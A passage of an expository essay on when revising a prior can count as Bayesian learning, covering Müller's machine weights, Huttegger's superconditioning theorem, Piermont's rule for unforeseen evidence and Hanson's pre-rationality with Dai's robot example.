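Müller's attempt to find natural weights for machines was in effect an attempt to end the regress at a fixed point. He wanted weights μ that satisfy

μ(U) = Σ μ(V) × P_V(U)

where the sum runs over all universal machines V and P_V(U) is the chance that V comes to behave like U on random input. Recalculating such weights one level up would leave them unchanged. Since his random walk over machines never settles down, no weights for the full set of universal machines satisfy the equation.

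An agent unsure whether to use M or the speed prior S_Kt might give each a weight of one half. This mixture is as incomputable as M, because anyone who could compute it could subtract the S_Kt part, which is computable, and recover M. The same is true for any positive weight on M, so an agent that needs a computable prior has to give M no weight. The equal mixture also predicts almost as well as M. Since S_Kt(x) is never more than M(x), the mixture always lies between half of M(x) and M(x), so its total loss is within one bit of M's.

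### When a change of belief can pass for learning

So far the candidates and their weights have been known. Suppose instead that we see only an agent's beliefs before and after a change. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell worked out in 1982 when such a change could have come from conditioning on something, perhaps a proposition that the agent has no words for. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, explains and extends their theorem. A change from P to P′ can be represented as conditioning in some larger space of possibilities exactly when there is a number B such that

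P′(ω) ≤ B × P(ω) for every possibility ω

This is the dominance condition again, with the old beliefs dominating the new ones. The condition is necessary because learning a proposition of probability 1/B cannot multiply any other probability by more than B. It is sufficient because we can split P into two parts, a fraction 1/B with the same proportions as P′ and a remainder, and let the proposition be "we are in the first part". If someone's probability for heads moves from 0.5 to 0.9, B is 1.8. The change is equivalent to hearing a bell that had a 5/9 chance of ringing, where heads has a probability of 0.9 if it rings and zero if it doesn't.

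When there are finitely many possibilities, the condition only forbids raising a probability from zero, so Yudkowsky's super-update satisfies it. Moving a hypothesis from one in a quadrillion to even odds is equivalent to learning something that had a probability of at most two in a quadrillion.

The condition is harder to meet when the list is infinite. For example, an agent might decide that it gave slow worlds too little weight, and change the weight of the time budget of 2^k steps from 2^−k to 1/(k(k+1)). The budget of 2^20 steps becomes about 2,500 times as probable, and the budget of 2^40 steps about 670 million times. This factor grows without limit as k increases, so the agent cannot have learned any proposition that would produce the change. The opposite change never multiplies a weight by more than 1.5, and is equivalent to learning a proposition with a probability of 2/3. The first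 change fails only because of budgets far down the list. If the agent considers only the first thousand budgets, both changes meet the condition.

#### Single changes and whole policies

Huttegger's main extension covers all the beliefs an agent might adopt, not only those it does adopt. Together, these possible changes can be represented as learning which member of a partition is true, if and only if the agent's old beliefs are a weighted average of the possible new ones. This condition is a general form of the reflection principle.

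The agent that the bookmaker exploited fails this test, although its revision passes when taken alone. The agent gave the news A a probability of 0.01 and, given A, gave the event E a probability of 0.2. On learning A, it gave E a probability of 0.8 instead. Its probability for A and E together rose from 0.002 to 0.8, a factor of 400, so the change could come from learning something that had one chance in 400. The agent fails when the test also includes the beliefs it would adopt if A were false. Only the beliefs it adopts after learning A give A any probability, so they must have a weight of 0.01 for the average to match its original probability for A. The average then gives A and E together a probability of 0.008, but the agent had given them 0.002.

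#### A representation is not a belief

Passing Huttegger's test does not show that an agent held the larger prior. The proof builds the larger space from the new beliefs, by pairing each possibility with a label for the beliefs the agent will adopt. This requires already knowing how the agent would revise, so the result does not explain why it revises that way. The construction that fits Ortoleva's rule to almost any behaviour has the same weakness.

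Huttegger also gives a case in which the representation exists but the beliefs are defective. An agent will end up in one of two belief states, and in each it is 90 per cent sure that it is in the other. If its present beliefs are an average of the two, the change can be represented as learning under the theorem, even though it would not ordinarily be called learning. Huttegger therefore treats the test as at most a necessary condition for rational learning.

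Sometimes the larger prior is real. Huttegger describes a model due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which an engineer sees an automaton's probabilities jump for no visible reason, but the automaton is conditioning on propositions in its own machine language. The engineer could confirm this by examining the mechanism, but not from the jumps alone, because many different larger spaces would produce the same jumps.

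Even an agent that revives a hypothesis it had ruled out can be described as having a hidden prior. Conditioning the agent's latest beliefs on new evidence cannot revive the hypothesis, but its old and new beliefs might both come from an earlier prior conditioned on different evidence, as when someone forgets the evidence that ruled the hypothesis out. Almost any single change of mind therefore fits some prior, so the fit is only weak evidence that the agent had that prior.

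### Errors about one's own prior

An agent with limited computing power can misjudge what its own prior implies, as Yudkowsky argued. The proof that candidate priors merge into an average assumes the agent knows every P_i(x). An agent that has run only some of the relevant programs can only estimate these values, and it can improve its estimates by computing more, without new observations or a change to its prior.

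We could also say that the doubling agent never had a prior over budgets and was trying to follow M all along, with each doubling giving a better approximation to M. As T grows, M_T(x) rises towards M(x), and once the agent's budget reaches 2^30 steps, its odds in the table are exactly those M would give. We can't tell from its next-bit forecasts whether its "real" prior is M or D, because that depends on what the agent is trying to calculate.

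On this reading the agent is correcting its arithmetic, which is a legitimate reason to change a stated probability but doesn't justify a special response to surprise. An agent approximating M should raise its budget whenever it has time to spare. A surprise can be evidence that the extra computation is more likely to be worthwhile, but the prior the agent is approximating stays the same.

In a more ambitious version of this defence, an agent may be unsure which prior is its own, or which one it ought to have. In a dialogue in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, the sceptical speaker argues that an agent that trusts its future beliefs can treat them as evidence. Given that its future beliefs will be P′, it assigns X the probability P′(X), so there is "no need for an extra change-of-prior process". The reply is that the agent's present beliefs would have to contain every set of beliefs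 it might come to have, and these may be as large as the present ones or larger. Simply moving to new beliefs can take much less computation.

The dialogue then imagines an AI that is meant to act on the human prior. Its designers have narrowed this down to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one would lead to catastrophe. Even the sceptic wants the AI to find out which is correct. Treating this as ordinary learning has the odd result that the weather becomes evidence of what people believed. For example, suppose the first candidate gives rain a probability of 0.9 each day and the second gives it 0.1, independently of other days, and the AI thinks them equally likely to be the human prior. If it defers to whichever is correct, a rainy day raises the probability of the first candidate from 0.5 to 0.9.

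The AI could avoid this by changing the weights only when it learns something about people, for instance in interviews, but then it faces the other half of the dilemma. Before any rain, it gives one rainy day a probability of 0.5 and two in a row 0.41, so its probability of rain tomorrow given rain today is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. But after a rainy day it still weights the two candidates equally, so it puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.5. Learning which prior to use is a different task from learning which one predicts best, and an agent that separates them cannot be conditioning on a single prior.

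### Hypotheses that no one had formulated

An agent cannot have averaged over a theory that nobody had thought of. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, distinguishes two ways this is a problem for Bayesians. If an ideal agent has probabilities for all propositions, including theories that no one will think of for centuries, then nothing is ever new to it. If it has probabilities only for the propositions it knows about, these already add up to 1, so a new theory such as general relativity would have started with probability zero and stayed there.

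An agent with a universal prior is in the first situation, at least for computable hypotheses. Real agents are in the second, and adding a catch-all hypothesis doesn't let them calculate the average, because the catch-all has no P_i(x). Romanovskiy argues that an agent should leave the catch-all's prior indefinite too.

In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2019) proposes a rule that keeps as much of Bayesian updating as possible. The agent first extends its prior to the new possibilities without changing any existing probability, then conditions as usual. In Piermont's example, a patient assigns probability 1/2 to disease A and 1/4 each to B and C. A doctor then explains that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests rule out C2.

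| How the patient divides C | A | B | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 equally likely | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| C2 three times as likely as C1 | 8/13 | 4/13 | 1/13 |

A stays twice as probable as B in both cases, because the news does not bear on either. The rest depends on a division that the patient had never considered before the call. The less the news relates to what the agent had in mind, the more freedom this leaves. In the extreme case, where the evidence neither contains nor rules out any earlier possibility as a whole, Piermont proves that the only remaining constraint is that probabilities of zero stay at zero. Almost any reaction then counts as conditioning by Bayes' rule. For finitely many possibilities, this constraint is exactly Diaconis and Zabell's condition.

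This is the best case for saying that an agent can revise its prior without having had a larger one. The larger prior exists only in retrospect, and the agent's earlier bets did not reflect it. But the case is weaker if the agent follows a fixed policy on new ideas. If the policy gives every new program p a weight of 2^−|p|, it settled the weights before the agent thought of any of the programs, and they are the weights of M. An agent that is itself a program always has such a policy, though a person may not. Its code determines which hypotheses it will generate and how it will weigh them, even if nobody has written the policy down, so its forecasts define a D.

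### Where a prior came from

An agent might also have a reason to distrust its prior that is unrelated to failed predictions. Suppose you learned that someone had put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and changed your prior at random. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson says you would probably want to reverse the change. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, formalizes this intuition as a condition called pre-rationality.

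The difficulty is that standard models treat everybody's prior as known from the start, which leaves no room for beliefs about how the priors arose. Hanson therefore gives each agent a pre-prior q, a distribution over both the state of the world and the priors that all the agents receive. An agent i is pre-rational if, for every event E,

q(E, given that the agents received priors p_1, p_2, …) = p_i(E)

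In other words, the agent's prior is what its pre-prior would become on learning who received which prior.

It follows that once the agent knows its own prior, it learns nothing more about E from the priors of others. In Hanson's example, two astronomers have the same data, but one believes the universe is infinite and the other believes it is finite. If both are pre-rational, neither can think that nature was just as likely to have swapped their priors if the universe is finite as if it is infinite. Each must believe that their own prior was sensitive to the size of the universe, and that the other's was sensitive to it only through its connection with their own. People who attribute their different priors to genes cannot believe this, because genetic inheritance gives siblings the same chances and has no connection with astronomy. Hanson concludes that agents who agree enough about where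 their priors came from must have the same prior.

The pre-prior is explicitly a prior over priors, so pre-rationality accepts the dilemma's main point and uses the pre-prior to criticise particular priors. It is less clear whether pre-rationality can guide an agent. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* recounts an example from Dai in which a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will give heads a probability of 2/3 or 1/3 in future tosses. The robot knows this, and knows that the programmer's toss had no influence on the others. Its pre-prior must therefore give future heads the same probability in both cases. Pre-rationality requires 2/3 in one case and 1/3 in the other, so no pre-prior can satisfy both constraints.

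The robot doesn't violate any law of probability, however. It can be certain that its prior came from a coin toss and still give heads a probability of two thirds. Dai complained that Hanson doesn't explain how such a robot could become pre-rational, or why it would want to. Hanson replied that finding a procedure to make any agent fully rational is too hard to do all at once, and that the paper only adds one more constraint to the list. That is a fair defence of the condition as a standard for judging priors, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to change its prior.

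Another objection is that actual agents don't have pre-priors. The essay compares Dai's robot with one whose memory is sometimes altered by cosmic rays. The second robot's designer can allow for this in advance, so that the robot repairs its beliefs when it finds evidence of damage. The possibility of damage is then already part of its prior, and the repair is an ordinary update. But nothing in the prior of Dai's robot connects the programmer's toss with a need for repair.

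Readers of the essay also disagreed about whether an agent in this position should average its prior with those that others received. One imagined people who roll a die at birth for each proposition and set their prior to a tenth of the result. The average is 0.35, which has no more to do with the truth than any single roll, so moving to it seemed pointless. Another replied that averaging reduces the variance. If squared error is what matters, this is right, because averaging lowers the expected squared error by about 0.03 whether the proposition is true or false. The gain is small, and averaging removes only the noise in the rolls, not a bias that everyone shares.

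The same reasoning applies to a reference machine. If a designer chose between two machines by tossing a coin, an agent that knows this and shares Hanson's intuition would average the two machines' Solomonoff priors, which adds at most one bit to its total log loss compared with using either prior alone. Most designers instead choose a machine because it is familiar or easy to describe. To correct for that, the agent has to judge which other machines the designer might have chosen and how likely each was. The corrected prior weights the machines by these probabilities, so it is again the Solomonoff prior of a single machine.
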